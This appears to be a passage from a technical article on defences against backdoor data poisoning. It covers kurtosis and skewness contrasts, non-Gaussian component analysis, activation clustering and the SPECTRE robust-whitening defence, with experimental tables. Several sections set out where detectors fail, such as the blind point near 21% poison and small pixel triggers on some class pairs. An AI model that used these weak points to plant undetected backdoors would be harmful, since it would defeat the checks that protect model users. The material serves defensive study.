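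### A blind point at 21%

The excess kurtosis has the same sign as the factor 1 − 6ε(1 − ε). It is positive when one group is rare and negative when the two groups are balanced, as in the earlier examples with ten values. At ε = (3 − √3)/6, or about 21.1%, it is zero however far apart the groups are. Virta and colleagues credit this observation to Preston (1953). By symmetry, it is also zero at 78.9%, where the anomalies would be the majority.

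An attack could plausibly reach this share. In a class with 5,000 clean images, the attacker would need to add about 1,340 poisoned ones, which is 2.7% of a training set of 50,000.

In finite samples, the problem affects a much wider range of ε than a single value. Radojičić and colleagues derived formulas for how precisely different contrasts estimate the separating direction in large samples, compared with linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels. The table applies these formulas to two groups 6 standard deviations apart. Its last three columns show how many times more samples each contrast needs than linear discriminant analysis to reach the same precision. **Skewness** measures lopsidedness as the average third power of the values after rescaling them to mean zero and variance one. The combined contrast adds 0.8 times the squared skewness to 0.2 times the squared excess kurtosis.

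| ε | Excess kurtosis | Skewness | Samples needed, kurtosis | Samples needed, skewness | Samples needed, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 1.3 | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 5% | 6.0 | 2.1 | 2.2× | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.5× | 1.8× | 2.8× |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.2 | about 440× | 3.3× | 3.7× |
| 21.1% | 0 | 1.1 | fails | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| 30% | −1.0 | 0.7 | 7.9× | 7.3× | 1.9× |
| 50% | −1.6 | 0 | 1.6× | fails | 1.6× |

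Because of the change of sign, looking only for high kurtosis can also miss the outliers. In *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016) study a close relative of ICA that ranks directions from highest to lowest kurtosis. With one shifted Gaussian group, the outlier direction comes first if outliers make up less than 21% of the data and last if they make up more, so keeping only the top few directions would discard it in the second case. Maximising the squared or absolute excess kurtosis, as FastICA in effect does, avoids this mistake but doesn't help when outliers make up exactly 21% of the data.

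Skewness works well when the minority makes up 21% of the data, because the distribution is still lopsided. For two Gaussian groups, skewness is zero only when they are equal in size. In ten-dimensional simulations, Radojičić and colleagues found that it also worked best in small samples, perhaps because third powers are easier to estimate than fourth powers. But skewness is also zero when two equal anomalous groups lie on opposite sides of the clean one. The kurtosis method of Archimbaud and colleagues can still rank their direction first if the two groups together make up less than a third of the data.

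Log-cosh is only slightly better than kurtosis near ε = 21%. Hyvärinen's condition for its convergence replaces the requirement that the source's excess kurtosis is not zero, so a source can satisfy one condition and not the other. But for groups 6 standard deviations apart, the log-cosh contrast is about −0.07 at ε = 5%, −0.004 at 21.1% and 0.04 at 50%. It passes through zero at about 22%, so log-cosh has its own blind point close to that of kurtosis.

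Log-cosh is less sensitive than kurtosis to stray samples. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 samples are Gaussian along some direction and one lies ten standard deviations out. The excess kurtosis along that direction is about 7.7, compared with 6.0 for the group of 50 anomalous samples in a 1,000-sample version of the invented data set. Ranking by kurtosis would therefore put the stray sample's direction above the group's. The log-cosh contrast is about −0.02 for the stray sample and −0.07 for the group, so ranking by its magnitude reverses the order. A defender looking for a poisoned group would prefer the log-cosh ranking, but one looking for a single odd input might not.

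The combined contrast is the safest choice in the table for a defender who doesn't know ε. It is maximized at the separating direction for every ε, and at the shares listed it needs at most about four times as many samples as the labelled method. Radojičić and colleagues recommend the weight of 0.8, although in their simulations the combined contrast also lost accuracy at shares near 21% when samples were few. Virta and colleagues mixed three photographs with twelve images of pure noise. Using skewness or kurtosis alone, they recovered two photographs well and a third with some noise, while the combination recovered all three. Jin, Risk and Matteson (2018), in *Optimization and Testing in Linear Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, also found that the combination did much better in simulations than either measure alone.

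These results assume that both groups have the same covariance, which may not hold when one group contains a trigger. *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026) extends the analysis of the combined contrast to a family of distributions in which a hidden random variable changes both the mean and the spread. Under some conditions, the contrast is again largest along a direction of the same form as Σ⁻¹Δ.

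### Non-Gaussian component analysis

If an activation has 4,096 coordinates and a single shifted group is the only departure from a Gaussian, then 4,095 directions are Gaussian noise. Standard ICA allows at most one Gaussian source, so it can't identify these directions individually, but a defender doesn't need them.

**Non-Gaussian component analysis**, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2006, divides the whitened space into two perpendicular subspaces. The data are Gaussian in one subspace, and in the other they are independent of the Gaussian part and non-Gaussian along every direction. The aim is to find the non-Gaussian subspace and treat the Gaussian one as noise. Goyal and Shetty (2018), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis using Entropy Methods*, note that the method is most useful when the noise is about as large as the signal, because methods like PCA, which select directions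 by variance, do not directly apply.

Unlike ICA, non-Gaussian component analysis lets the non-Gaussian coordinates depend on one another. This matters if an attacker uses two triggers and each poisoned sample carries only one. Each trigger shifts activations in a different direction, and no sample is shifted in both, so the shifts are not independent. ICA's independence assumption then fails, but a two-dimensional non-Gaussian subspace still describes the data. Clustering the samples within that subspace may reveal the groups.

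Both methods are forms of projection pursuit, which searches for projections that score highly on some index of interest. Virta and colleagues trace it to Friedman and Tukey in 1974, and cite Huber's 1985 argument that the least Gaussian projections are the most interesting. PCA uses variance as the index, while FastICA with kurtosis uses the absolute excess kurtosis of whitened data.

Goyal and Shetty search for the Gaussian directions first. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. Their algorithm looks for the direction of highest entropy, which must be noise, removes it, and searches again in what remains. When no Gaussian directions are left, the remaining space is the non-Gaussian subspace. Because the algorithm removes noise first, the remaining data still fit the model after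 an imperfect step, and errors build up slowly.

### How many directions are not Gaussian?

A search for the most non-Gaussian direction always returns one, even from pure noise. The defender therefore needs a test of how many of the directions found are real. Radojicic and Nordhausen (2020), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, describe one that uses a second matrix alongside the covariance matrix. For whitened data z with p coordinates, this fourth-moment matrix is

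E[‖z‖² zzᵀ] / (p + 2)

It resembles a covariance matrix that gives more weight to samples far from the mean. Its eigenvalue is 1 along a Gaussian direction and 1 + κ/(p + 2) along an independent source with excess kurtosis κ. In the invented data set, p is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 for the horizontal axis and 1 + 6.0/4, or about 2.5, for the vertical axis.

Eigenvalues computed from a finite sample are never exactly 1, so the test has to allow for this. It uses these steps to check whether exactly k directions are non-Gaussian.

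1. Compute the p eigenvalues, and set aside the k that lie farthest from 1.
2. Add up the squared distances of the remaining p − k eigenvalues from 1, and multiply by the number of samples. A large total suggests that more than k directions are non-Gaussian.
3. Build an artificial data set in which the hypothesis is true. Draw samples with replacement from the original data, keep their values along the k set-aside directions, and replace everything else with fresh Gaussian noise.
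4. Repeat the first two steps on the artificial data. Do this for many such data sets, 200 in the paper's simulations.
5. Reject the hypothesis if only a small share of the artificial totals, say 5%, are as large as the real one.

Raising k from 0 until the test no longer rejects gives an estimate of the number of non-Gaussian directions. Radojicic and Nordhausen tried the test on data with three non-Gaussian directions out of six. It rejected the true number in 4% to 6% of runs, close to the intended 5%. With 500 samples, it rejected the hypothesis of only two directions in 36% of runs, so the procedure would often have missed a direction. With 4,000 samples, it rejected that hypothesis in 99% of runs.

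The test has the same weakness as kurtosis. In a second simulation, one of the three sources was a mixture of two Gaussian groups, with 21.1% of the samples in the smaller one, and the test did poorly, as theory predicts. It also did poorly after Radojicic and Nordhausen shifted 0.5% of the samples. A different pair of matrices that give less weight to distant samples worked in both cases. With that pair, the eigenvalue expected for Gaussian noise is not known in advance, so the test instead checks whether the remaining eigenvalues are equal.

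Archimbaud and colleagues measured how much it helps to select directions before scoring samples. They generated datasets of 1,000 samples, 20 of them outliers, and compared the fourth-moment method with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which uses every direction. They chose how many directions to keep by comparing the eigenvalues with those of simulated Gaussian data. They averaged the results over five arrangements of the outliers.

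| Dimensions | Outliers found, selected directions | Clean samples flagged | Outliers found, Mahalanobis distance | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96.7% | 0.7% | 94.1% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 91.4% | 0.6% | 72.8% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 0.8% | 52.0% | 2.4% |

The advantage grows with the dimension, since the noise in every extra direction adds to the Mahalanobis distance. PCA was not competitive because it flagged too many clean samples, even when Archimbaud and colleagues gave it the best possible number of components. However, the clean data were exactly Gaussian in all five arrangements, so any non-Gaussian direction had to come from the outliers. Clean activations may also have non-Gaussian directions, and neither ICA nor a test of this kind can distinguish those from directions created by an attack.

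## Activation clustering: ICA followed by two-means clustering

After finding non-Gaussian directions, a defender still has to decide which samples, if any, to remove. Activation clustering (Chen et al., 2018) uses ICA only to reduce the dimension of the activations. The defender then splits each class's activations into two clusters and tests whether either cluster looks poisoned to decide what to remove.

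### The procedure

1. Train the network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Record each training sample's activation at the last hidden layer, and group the activations by the label that the network outputs. If the backdoor works, the stickered stop signs end up among the speed limits.
3. Reduce each group's activations to ten independent components.
4. Split each group into two clusters with two-means.
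5. Test whether one of the clusters is poisoned.
6. Remove or relabel the poisoned samples and repair the network.

**Two-means** is the k-means algorithm with k = 2. It starts with two initial centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The sum of squared distances between samples and their centres never increases from one round to the next. Chen and colleagues also tried three other clustering algorithms and found two-means the fastest and most accurate.

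### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

Since two-means splits clean classes too, Chen and colleagues propose three tests for step 5.

In **exclusionary reclassification**, the defender trains a second network without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify the samples in that cluster. Let l be the number of samples classified as their training label, and p the number classified as the most common other class. If l/p is below 1, the cluster is probably poisoned, and the other class is probably the source. For example, if the cluster contains 100 images labelled as speed limit signs, and the new network classifies 90 as stop signs and 5 as speed limit signs, the score is 5/90, or about 0.06. The test relies on the poisoned samples being mislabelled, because poisoned images that really do look like speed limit signs would be classified as such and pass.

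The **relative size** test needs no retraining. The defender assumes a maximum share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned, and treats any cluster at or below that share as suspect.

The **silhouette score** measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other samples in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the samples in the other cluster. The sample's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the silhouette score is the average over all samples. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means the clusters hardly differ. If the score is high, the defender distrusts the smaller cluster. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no trusted set to calibrate on.

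### The 2018 experiments

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner. Every poisoned digit had the label of the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0, so all ten classes were targets. With 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the samples correctly, and the results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical.

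Activation clustering had an F1 score of 99.96%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. It is stricter than accuracy, which can mislead here because calling every sample clean would be 90% accurate.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. Accuracy fell to 58.6%, worse than flagging nothing, and the F1 score was 15.8%. At 33% poison, accuracy rose to 90.8% and the F1 score to 86.4%. The pixel version also used ten independent components and two-means, so the better results of the activation version came from using activations instead of pixels, not from ICA.

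The method made no errors on road signs cropped from video filmed in a moving car, at poison levels of 15% and 33%. It also made none on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, where the attack added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews and the larger one 4,798, so the paper's 10% poison level is relative to the clean reviews. The poisoned reviews made up 9.1% of the class.

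Clustering still separated poisoned from clean activations in varied classes, rather than splitting them along their natural divisions. Chen and colleagues tested this on the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, and on a class of warning signs that ranged from pedestrian crossings to road dips. In several runs the poison came from more than one source class. Detection accuracy never fell below 99.9%, and the lowest F1 score was 99.68%. They suggest that the poison remains distinct because the network must still tell the source class from the target class to classify clean inputs accurately.

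These results are excellent, but the test conditions were fairly easy. The networks were small, the triggers were visible patterns or a fixed word, and poisoned samples made up at least 9% of the class. The method performed less well in later tests on other attacks and networks.

The tests for deciding which classes were poisoned gave more mixed results. The table compares each class with and without poison.

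| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
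| Speed limits | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Relative cluster size works well when few samples are poisoned. But the poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71, and two clean classes split 30 to 70, so a size threshold high enough to catch the warning signs is within about one percentage point of flagging clean data.

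The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlap. A threshold of 0.12 catches eight of the ten poisoned classes and flags no clean ones. Lowering it to 0.09 catches all ten but also flags five clean classes. The warning signs scored 0.09 both clean and poisoned, so Chen and colleagues are not quite right that each class scored consistently higher when poisoned.

Exclusionary reclassification made no mistakes with a threshold of 1, since poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. In nine of the ten poisoned classes, the new network assigned at least 90% of the left-out samples to their source class. In the tenth, speed limits, it assigned only 45%. Chen and colleagues recommend this test, though it requires training another network.

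A defender can also inspect the clusters. Chen and colleagues suggest viewing a mosaic or an average of each cluster's images, or listing the main topics of each cluster's text. In the smaller cluster of reviews, both topics included the stem of the trigger word, alongside words such as "good" and "fun" that are odd in negative reviews.

To repair the digit network, which had been trained with 33% poison, they restored the poisoned samples' source labels and continued training on those samples alone. This took 14 passes through the samples, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data set. The network's per-class error on a mixture of clean and triggered test digits fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

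### Why the ICA search makes no difference to the clusters

Chen and colleagues report that ICA worked better than PCA, but they give no numbers for the comparison. Their plots show clean and poisoned activations as two distinct groups on the first three principal components, so PCA evidently worked to some extent too.

If they used FastICA, its search for non-Gaussian directions cannot be the reason for the improvement. Vicente, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2006), in *Equivalence of some common linear feature extraction techniques for appearance-based object recognition*, explain why. They wanted to know why some studies of face recognition had found ICA better than PCA while others had found no difference or the reverse. When FastICA reduces data to k components, it keeps k principal components, whitens them to get z, and then rotates the result. If R is the rotation, the output is s = Rᵀz. For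 any two samples,

‖s₁ − s₂‖² = (z₁ − z₂)ᵀRRᵀ(z₁ − z₂) = ‖z₁ − z₂‖²

because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The rotation changes every coordinate and leaves every distance alone. The four clean samples used earlier illustrate this. Whitening and then turning the axes by 45 degrees gives their independent components.

| Pair of samples | Distance after PCA | Distance after PCA and whitening | Distance after ICA |
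|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) and (2, 2) | 8.49 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| (6, 4) and (4, 6) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| (8, 8) and (6, 4) | 4.47 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

FastICA's output is a rotation of the whitened principal components, even if the search stops early or gets stuck at a poor optimum and misses the right directions. Two-means depends only on distances between samples and centres, and these don't change when both are rotated together. From matching starting points, it therefore gives the same clusters and silhouette score on FastICA's output as on the whitened components.

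Vicente and colleagues tested the argument on 400 photographs of 40 people, identifying each face by its nearest neighbour. FastICA and whitened PCA performed equally with 5 to 200 components. Infomax, an ICA algorithm whose output need not be an exact rotation of the whitened data, gave somewhat different results, mostly when the number of components was very low or very high.

### What whitening changes

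If the same components are retained, any advantage of FastICA over plain PCA must therefore come from whitening or from luck in the choice of starting centres. Whitening can change the clusters. Two-means searches for the split that removes the most variance, leaving samples closest to their own cluster's centre. Splitting a Gaussian direction through the middle removes 2/π, or about 64%, of its variance, while separating a clean group from a distant minority removes roughly the variance that the shift added.

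We reuse the invented data set, with clean variances of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically and 5% anomalous samples, but move the anomalous mean from (0, 6) to (0, 7).

| | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the mixture | 4 | 3.33 |
| Variance removed by the best cut, before whitening | 2.55 | 2.33 |
| Variance removed by the best cut, after whitening | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Before whitening, two-means minimizes the squared distance within clusters by cutting the horizontal axis, which divides the clean samples in half and spreads the anomalies over both clusters. After whitening, cutting the vertical axis minimizes that distance and isolates the anomalies.

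Whitening can also make two-means miss anomalies that it would find after plain PCA. Suppose the clean variance is 1 in both directions and the shift is 5. Before whitening, the vertical cut reduces the within-cluster variance by 1.21 and the horizontal cut by only 0.64, so two-means finds the anomalies. After whitening, the vertical cut reduces it by only 0.55 and the horizontal cut still by 0.64, so two-means misses them.

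In this Gaussian model, the shift two-means needs after whitening depends only on the poison fraction. It is about 4.2 clean standard deviations at ε = 10%, 6 at 5% and 13 at 1%. Before whitening, it also depends on how much the clean data vary in other directions. ICA's reported advantage would make sense if the activations Chen and colleagues studied had a few clean directions with very large variance, but without the figures this is a guess.

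Whitening also helps explain why the silhouette scores were low even when the clusters were almost perfect. Suppose the two groups differ along one of ten whitened directions and have no scatter along it. Since the variance along that direction is 1, the squared gap between the groups must be 1/(ε(1 − ε)), which is 7.8 when the poisoned fraction ε is 15%. The other nine directions each add 2 on average to the squared distance between two samples, for a total of 18. Distances are then about √18 = 4.2 within a group and √25.8 = 5.1 between groups, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.23 at 9% poison, 0.11 at 30%, and about 0.06 for a clean Gaussian class cut in half. In the experiments, the reviews with 9% poison scored 0.30 and the warning signs with about 30% scored 0.09.

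A threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 therefore suits ten components but may not suit other numbers. With 15% poison, the same perfect separation would score about 0.25 with six components and 0.12 with fourteen. Chen and colleagues got roughly equal results with six, ten and fourteen components, but they judged those clusters by exclusionary reclassification, which does not use distances.

### Public implementations

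Software libraries differ in whether they whiten the activations. Chen and colleagues released their method in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, IBM's open-source security library. Its documentation for *art.defences.detector.poison* lists PCA, FastICA and t-SNE (a nonlinear method mostly used for plotting) as ways to reduce the dimension of the activations. Users choose the reduction method, so two people can run the same defence on the same network but cluster the activations using different distances.

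TrojanVision, a toolkit for backdoor research, uses FastICA with ten components by default in its *training_filtering*. It calls scikit-learn's FastICA routine. According to scikit-learn's *FastICA*, the routine by default rescales every component to variance one, as the rotation argument requires. An older scikit-learn page, *sklearn.decomposition.FastICA*, gives a different default, which whitens the data but leaves the variance arbitrary. As long as all components share the same variance, the older default multiplies every distance by the same factor and affects neither two-means nor the silhouette score.

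By contrast, *defense.ac*, part of the BackdoorBench benchmark of attacks and defences, describes the reduction step as PCA. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2022) also calls it PCA in its summary of the 2018 method. If the PCA step leaves out whitening, as scikit-learn's does by default, the clusters can be better or worse than those of the original method. A published score for "activation clustering" is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

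By default, TrojanVision flags a cluster if the silhouette score is above 0.1 and the cluster holds less than 35% of the class. Applied to the 2018 figures, this rule would catch eight poisoned classes but miss the warning-sign class. It would also flag one clean class, the merged 7s, 8s and 9s. The result for digit 2 is unclear because its score rounds to 0.10.

### When the rotation does matter

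The rotation matters once a defender treats components individually. Vicente and colleagues tested this on face recognition by choosing the best one, two or three of 5, 10 or 20 components. FastICA and whitened PCA now gave clearly different results, but neither was better overall. Neither method uses the labels, so whether a single component separates the classes depends on the data.

ICA is more likely to help with a shifted minority, for example by making it possible to separate the groups with a threshold on a single component. In the invented data set with the original shift of 6, the two groups are 3.6 apart after whitening, with a scatter of 0.6 within each group along the line between them. If this gap were spread equally across ten whitened principal components, the groups would be only 1.15 apart on each, with a scatter of nearly 1, and no threshold on one component could separate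 them. ICA can rotate the axes so that one component contains the whole gap.

Another use is to keep only the most non-Gaussian components before clustering. In the example with a shift of 5, whitening made two-means split the data along the horizontal axis. The excess kurtosis is about 4.4 on the vertical axis and zero on the horizontal one, so a defender who ranks components by kurtosis would keep the vertical one. Two-means on that component alone finds almost all the anomalies and would wrongly flag about ten clean activations in a sample of 1,000. The 2018 method doesn't get this benefit because it keeps all ten components. Neither use helps if the PCA step has already dropped the direction that separates the groups.

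## Whitening with an estimate of the clean covariance

ICA and activation clustering whiten a class's activations with the covariance matrix of all the samples, including the poisoned ones. Whitening with the covariance of the clean samples alone would make the anomalies much easier to find, but the defender must estimate this matrix without knowing which samples are clean.

### The choice on the invented data

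In the invented data set, the clean variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the shifted 5% minority raises the vertical variance to 2.71. Ordinary whitening uses the covariance of all the samples and makes both variances 1, so ICA needs higher moments. Whitening with the clean covariance divides by the clean standard deviations, 2 and 1, which leaves a variance of 1 horizontally and 2.71 vertically. The vertical axis is now the first principal component, so PCA finds the anomalies it missed before.

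The same thing happens in any number of dimensions if both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ. After whitening with Σ, the covariance of the mixture is

I + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and δ is the shift between the means in units of the clean spread. The variance is 1 + ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖² along δ and 1 in every perpendicular direction. With unlimited samples, even a tiny shift would come first. In the original coordinates, projecting on δ amounts to projecting on Σ⁻¹Δ, the direction that ICA estimates from higher moments. Variance has no blind point at 21.1%, where excess kurtosis vanishes. With that share of anomalies, the vertical variance in the example would be 7.

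Whitening with all the samples also limits the distance between the groups, because a larger shift increases the standard deviation it is divided by. The whitened gap is always below 1/√(ε(1 − ε)), which is about 4.6 when ε is 5%. In the example, the gap is 3.6 after ordinary whitening and 6 after whitening with the clean covariance.

### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

*Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019) notes that a single corrupted sample can distort the ordinary covariance matrix by any amount. A robust estimate limits the distortion from a small fraction of corrupted samples. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* gives such an estimate for Gaussian clean data, including when the mean is unknown.

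1. **Cancel the mean.** Split the samples into two halves, pair them off, subtract one member of each pair from the other, and divide by √2. For clean pairs, the results have mean zero and the original covariance.
2. **Whiten** these differences with their own ordinary covariance, and discard any that lie extremely far out.
3. **Search** for a weighted sum of squares and products of the coordinates that varies much more than it would in Gaussian data.
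4. **Filter.** If the search finds one, discard the differences with the most extreme values of it and return to step 2. Otherwise, the covariance of the remaining differences is the estimate.

The search uses fourth moments to limit the effect of anomalies on the estimated second moments. If a coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1, its square has variance 2. On the vertical axis of the invented data, pairing reduces the excess kurtosis from 6.0 to 3.0, so the square has variance 5 rather than 2. The filter would therefore discard differences with large vertical values, most of which involve an anomaly.

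If ε is small and there are enough samples, the error of the estimate is guaranteed to be at most proportional to ε log(1/ε), whatever the dimension. When two Gaussian groups differ only in their means, the filter depends on the same positive kurtosis as ICA. Above about 21% anomalies, the filter would remove nothing and return the ordinary covariance, so whitening with this estimate would bring back the blind point.

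In simulations with 5% corruption and up to 100 dimensions, the estimate was almost as accurate as the ordinary covariance of the clean samples alone. This accuracy required some tuning, because a naive implementation of an earlier version often removed no outliers. The improved version adjusts its threshold until it discards roughly a fraction ε of the samples.

Plotting the first two principal components of genetic data from 1,387 Europeans produces a recognisable map of Europe. In one test, adding artificial samples ruined the map, and the robust estimate mostly restored it. But the filter also discarded real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey, which had only four people in the data. A defender should expect the same with activations, where a rare but legitimate kind of speed-limit sign could look like corruption.

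### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues built this estimator into their defence, SPECTRE, in 2021. It processes the activations of one class in five steps.

1. **Project** the activations on their top k singular vectors, with k chosen automatically. Robust estimation needs on the order of d²/ε² samples in d dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 5%, that is about 6.7 billion, and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000.
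2. **Estimate** the clean mean μ̂ and the clean covariance Σ̂ robustly.
3. **Whiten** every activation h, clean or poisoned, to get h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
4. **Score** the results with the quantum entropy score.
5. **Remove** the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned samples, and retrain.

Like Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE needs an estimate of how much poison there is, but it identifies the target class itself. It provisionally removes suspicious samples from each class, whitens the whole class with the covariance of the remaining samples, and computes the average score. If the removed samples were poisoned, they lie far from the center after this whitening and raise the average, so SPECTRE picks the class with the highest average. It identified the target class correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

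### The quantum entropy score

Let Σ̃ be the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over all samples in the class, and ‖Σ̃‖ its largest eigenvalue. The score is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

The matrix exponential, exp, keeps the eigenvectors of a matrix and replaces each eigenvalue x by eˣ. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the eigenvalues. If Σ̃ has eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues λⱼ, and λ₁ is the largest, the formula becomes a weighted sum of squared projections:

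τ = Σⱼ wⱼ(vⱼ·h̃)², with wⱼ proportional to exp(α(λⱼ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1))

The weights add up to 1, and the top direction has e^α times the weight of a direction with the clean variance of 1, where the defender chooses α. At α = 0, all weights are equal, and the score is the squared length of h̃ divided by k. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction, which is the Spectral Signatures score applied to whitened data. If there are 60 directions and all but the top one have variance 1, the top direction has 1.7% of the weight at α = 0, 48% at α = 4 and 98% at α = 8.

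Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) introduced the score in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* for data with several kinds of outlier. A score based on the top direction misses outliers in perpendicular directions, and distance from the mean misses groups whose members look ordinary individually. They therefore looked for weights that maximize the sum of the weights' entropy and α times the average variance. Entropy is highest when the weights are equal, so α sets the balance between concentrating on high-variance directions and covering many directions. The matrix exponential is the exact solution.

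Hayase and colleagues found α = 4 a good rule of thumb and used it in all their experiments. The table shows how many poisoned images SPECTRE failed to remove for different values of α, with triggers of one, two or three pixels.

| Attack | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 images | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
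| Three pixels, 62 images | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The 500 one-pixel images violated the assumption that both groups have the same covariance. Their whitened activations varied strongly in many directions, which pulled the top direction about 36 degrees away from the line between the two means. Squared length worked well for these images because their activations were generally far from the center. The 62 three-pixel images stood out along only one direction, so squared length, which weights every direction equally, obscured the signal with clean variation.

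### Results on CIFAR-10

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with two older defences. Each defence could remove 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, and the table shows how many poisoned images each one removed. Label-consistent attacks use poisoned images that look correctly labelled to a person. The table includes one of the three versions tested.

| Attack | Poisoned images | PCA defence | Clustering defence | SPECTRE |
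|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 35 | 241 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 40 | 249 |
| Label-consistent | 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Label-consistent | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |

When networks were retrained on data cleaned with SPECTRE, no pixel or periodic attack with at least 125 poisoned images worked more than 0.4% of the time. The networks still classified 92.5% to 93.5% of ordinary test images correctly. When an attack used only 15 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed none of them, but such attacks worked less than 2% of the time even without a defence.

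The clustering results are weak evidence of how well activation clustering works as Chen and colleagues designed it. The main text describes the baseline as standard two-means on the activations, and the appendix adds that PCA reduces the dimension first, without whitening or ICA. Because whitening can change the clusters, the original version might have done better or worse.

The baseline also used an oracle, which a real defender would not have, to identify the cluster with the larger share of poison. The defence then drew images at random from that cluster, repeating the clustering for each draw. Even with this help, it caught only 54 of 250 one-pixel images, while drawing at random from the whole class would have caught about 18. Two-means on unwhitened principal components failed here, but the experiment did not test ICA.

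These attacks labelled trucks as deer. SPECTRE was less reliable on the nine other pairs of classes that Hayase and colleagues tried. With a one-pixel trigger, it removed at least 493 of 500 poisoned images and at least 118 of 125 in every pair. With a three-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images, it removed fewer than 50 in five of the nine pairs. When the attack labelled dogs as cats, SPECTRE found one of the 125 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate rose from 53% to 67% after retraining. When the attack used 500 aeroplane images with the three-pixel trigger, labelled as trucks, SPECTRE removed 374, and the attack still worked 58% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned activations before the layer they inspected. If so, a better covariance estimate at that layer would not help.

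### How much the robust estimate contributes

Hayase and colleagues measured the effect of whitening by running SPECTRE without it, with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and with whitening based on the robust estimate. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
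| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Label-consistent | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

The counts for robust whitening differ slightly from those in the previous table, presumably because they come from separate runs.

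Ordinary whitening usually helped, because it stops high-variance clean directions from dominating the score. But it also makes every eigenvalue 1, so the quantum entropy score weights all directions equally and should behave much like a squared Mahalanobis distance. In 60 dimensions, the squared distance of a clean Gaussian sample is about 60, with a standard deviation of 11. With 250 poisoned images among 5,250, a shift of any size can add at most 20 to this distance, so the clean and poisoned distances overlap. Robust whitening removes that limit and leaves the poisoned direction with a larger eigenvalue.

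A defender with a trusted set can whiten with that set's covariance instead of a robust estimate. Dong and colleagues did this with word embeddings. Their clean data came from a passage of Sherlock Holmes and the outliers from Wikipedia articles, and they whitened both with the covariance of another Sherlock Holmes passage. They found that fairly rough approximations to the clean covariance were good enough.

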